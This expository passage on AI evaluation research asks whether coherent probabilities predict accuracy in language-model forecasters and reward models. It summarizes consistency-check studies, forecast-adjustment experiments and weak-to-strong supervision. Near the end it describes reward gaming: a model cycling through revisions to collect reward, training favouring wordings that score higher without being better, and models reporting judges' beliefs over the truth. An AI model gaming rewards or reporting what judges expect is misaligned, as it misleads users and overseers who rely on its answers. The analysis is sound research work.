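Coherence could still be a sign of accuracy even if the guaranteed gain is small. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested this on 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 more that they wrote from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended, but the outcomes were known by the time of the study.

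From these questions, they built groups of related ones and asked the models each question separately. They measured incoherence in two ways. The first is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model if its probabilities were opening prices that moved with every trade. For a claim and its negation, this equals the total relative entropy described earlier, so 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.01. The second measure allows for noise. It is the number of standard deviations the answers are from fitting together, calculated as if the model had estimated each probability by counting how often the event happened in simulated worlds.

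They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly each kind of incoherence correlated with the Brier score across models. A positive number means that less coherent models tended to be less accurate.

| Requirement | Platform questions: profit | Platform questions: noise | News questions: profit | News questions: noise |
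|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
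| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and 1 − P(B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Coherence on the two rules that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy most reliably. The simplest check, which compares a claim with its negation, predicted accuracy on the platform questions but not on the news questions, where the more coherent models were slightly less accurate.

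These correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, and stronger models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. That correlation was 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so incoherence predicted forecasting accuracy somewhat better than general ability did. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between coherence under rewording and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions.

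The violations were frequent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions. A failure means a conflict at least as large as giving an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, most models did very well on two coherence measures. Those measures cover far fewer kinds of relation, since they only compare possible outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000.

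### What happens when forecasts are adjusted

A correlation across models doesn't show that making one model more coherent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this too. For each question, a program asked GPT-4o mini one or more related questions, worked out the coherent prices that would give the trader the highest guaranteed profit, and used the new price as the forecast. For most of the checks, they then applied the same procedure to the adjusted forecasts, up to four times. On the news questions, the results were:

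| Check used for the adjustment | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds | Average violation of all ten checks after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.030 |
| Negation | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.046 |
| Two wordings | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.026 |
| Negation and two wordings | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.031 |
| Weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.017 |

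Adjusting for negation cut failures of the negation check from 43% to 9%, but it made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. The share of impossible values for P(A and B), for example, rose from 20% to 65%. Adjusting for either of the other two checks alone improved accuracy a little. Paleka and colleagues conclude that adjustment doesn't reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on checks it doesn't target.

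The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the Brier score here covers only the original questions, not their negations. If a model is worse at negated questions, using its answers to them to adjust the original forecasts can make those forecasts less accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on the negations, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original questions, although a coherent forecaster would score the same on both.

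The gains from rewording may also have little to do with coherence. Averaging several answers reduces random error even when the question is worded the same way each time. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on each question lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, while moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowered it by only 2.8%.

### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

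Yuan and colleagues argue that anyone repairing incoherent forecasts should consider why they differ. One forecast about an election may rest on news about a party's nomination and another on opinion polls, and someone who read both could make a better estimate than either. The researchers took 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write roughly six related questions for each. GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered every question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts for a test question and its related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and produced new forecasts. Yuan and colleagues had trained this model on past questions with known outcomes, penalizing it for incoherence and for moving far from the original forecasts.

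The table shows how each method changed the error and two kinds of incoherence. In the first kind, the probabilities for a complete set of outcomes don't add up to 1, and in the second, a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

| Method | Brier score | Failure to add up to 1 | Narrower event more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the incoherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
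| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| With ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The full method made the forecasts more coherent and more accurate, but the gain in accuracy didn't come from the coherence. Removing the incoherence penalty left accuracy about the same, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The related questions didn't clearly help either, since ten runs of the same question did nearly as well. The written reasoning made the large difference. When GPT-5.1 received the forecasts and the rules without the reasoning, it made the forecasts satisfy every rule but also made them less accurate.

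This result is still useful for developers because it shows they can make forecasts much more coherent without making them less accurate. But the method used known outcomes for training, and these aren't available for many of the questions people want reward models to judge.

### Coherence as a signal for reward models

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but a reward model often has to judge answers that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. They then compared the strong model's accuracy with that of the weak model and that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. On language tasks, the largest models often closed more than half of the gap between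 the two. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually closed only about 10% of it.

Burns and colleagues hoped that coherence could help, since it can be measured without correct labels. In one experiment, the strong model reworded each input, and a penalty pushed it to give both versions the same prediction. They saw no improvement. UK AISI later cited the study as evidence that such methods "often fail to provide useful signal for reward models". The rewording experiment supports that claim only indirectly, because it used text classification tasks and the researchers hadn't tuned the method carefully. Extra training on the text of the compared answers, without the labels, did help the reward models, closing about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap.

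The reward models that Wen and colleagues trained with ICM are more encouraging, but their success doesn't show that removing contradictions is enough to make judgements more accurate. ICM also relies on what a pretrained model has already learned about the answers people prefer.

### Coherent mistakes

A model can pass every check with beliefs about the world that are coherent but wrong. Always answering 0.5 passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, though they expect that passing many different checks is hard without a coherent model of the world. A forecaster could have such a model and still be inaccurate, for example by treating a list of unrelated events as independent coin tosses and giving each a probability of 0.5, any two together 0.25, and at least one of two 0.75. These probabilities all fit one joint distribution, but the Brier score for the single events is 0.25, the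 same as for someone who knows nothing.

A model may also learn to report what human judges would say instead of what is true. For example, judges who can't run a computer program might give it a 0.9 chance of working if its code looks tidy. If only 60% of tidy programs work, a model that reports the judges' view overstates the chance by 0.3. Its probabilities for "works" and "doesn't work" still add up to 1, and its answers to related questions will fit together if the judges' beliefs do. The same is true if it reports the average of many such judges' beliefs.

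Burns and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their strong models must have copied some of the weak model's mistakes, because they agreed with it more often than it was right. Larger models copied fewer, but Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not last, because future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

Coherence training might improve accuracy where people's mistakes conflict with one another, since a model can't repeat all of them and remain coherent. The model could then learn either the correct judgements or the ones the same people would make if they resolved their inconsistencies. Both are coherent, so coherence checks can't be used to tell which the model has learned.

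### The threat of exploitation

The older argument for coherence concerns losses, not accuracy. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and will pay a cent to swap any option for one they prefer. They start with a and pay to swap it for c, then c for b, then b for a. They have a again but are three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this for as long as they agree to swap. Incoherent probabilities lead to a similar guaranteed loss through bets, as in the earlier example of two tickets that cost 1.10 and pay 1.

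The usual reply is that this kind of exploitation requires a trader who knows the preferences and a victim who accepts every offer. A person might refuse the third swap because they remember the first two. Someone who offers bets can also change the price. At fixed prices of 0.6 and 0.5, a trader can sell a thousand pairs of tickets for a guaranteed profit of 100. The market maker in Paleka and colleagues' measure moves its prices after each trade, so at their standard market size the trader's guaranteed profit is only about 0.01.

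Coherence also protects against only guaranteed losses. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 when its true probability is 0.1 may be coherent but will still lose an average of 0.80 on each ticket they buy from a better-informed seller.

Training a language model against a preference or reward model meets some of the conditions for exploitation. Training searches for answers that get high ratings, and the rating model has to rate every answer and keeps no record of earlier ones. Whether a cycle can be exploited depends on how developers assign points. Suppose they reward each revision of a text by the log-odds that the new draft beats the old one, and three drafts form a cycle in which each is preferred to the one before it with probability 0.70. Each revision then gets 0.85 points, so the language model could repeat the cycle indefinitely and get 2.54 points each time. A single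 reward model would rule this out, but three separate ones that each judged one of the revisions might not.

Most training scores each finished answer once, so it gives a model no chance to exploit a cycle of preferences. Inconsistent scores for equivalent wordings are a more serious weakness. If these scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of a hundred wordings will score about 1.25 points above the average without being any better. Training makes such high-scoring wordings more common without anyone having to plan it. A reward model that scored all equivalent wordings equally would remove this gain, but it would still reward a coherent mistake, such as a preference for long answers. UK AISI warns that a reward model trained on flawed human judgements can learn to systematically approve subtly incorrect answers.

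### Incoherence as a warning

Incoherence is more useful for finding errors than for correcting them. When a question has a factual answer, the size of a conflict sets a minimum for the error. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for a claim and its negation add up to 1.1, so at least one must be off by at least 0.05. If both are 0.9, at least one must be off by at least 0.4. A large conflict therefore proves that there is a large error, but errors can also be large when the conflict is small.

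Conflicting judgements can warn of an error before anyone knows the right answer. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, so people can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known. A conflict can also show where more research would help. When a model searches the web separately for each question, two conflicting forecasts may each be reasonable given the articles it found, which is a reason to read both sets of articles.

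Conflicting judgements of taste may not involve an error. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, none of these preferences is false. A preference model, however, predicts what people will choose, so it can be wrong, but a cycle in its predictions doesn't prove an error, as the example of the three raters showed. Probabilities of 0.90 around a cycle can't all be right if each person ranks the options, but they can be if people's own preferences are cyclic.
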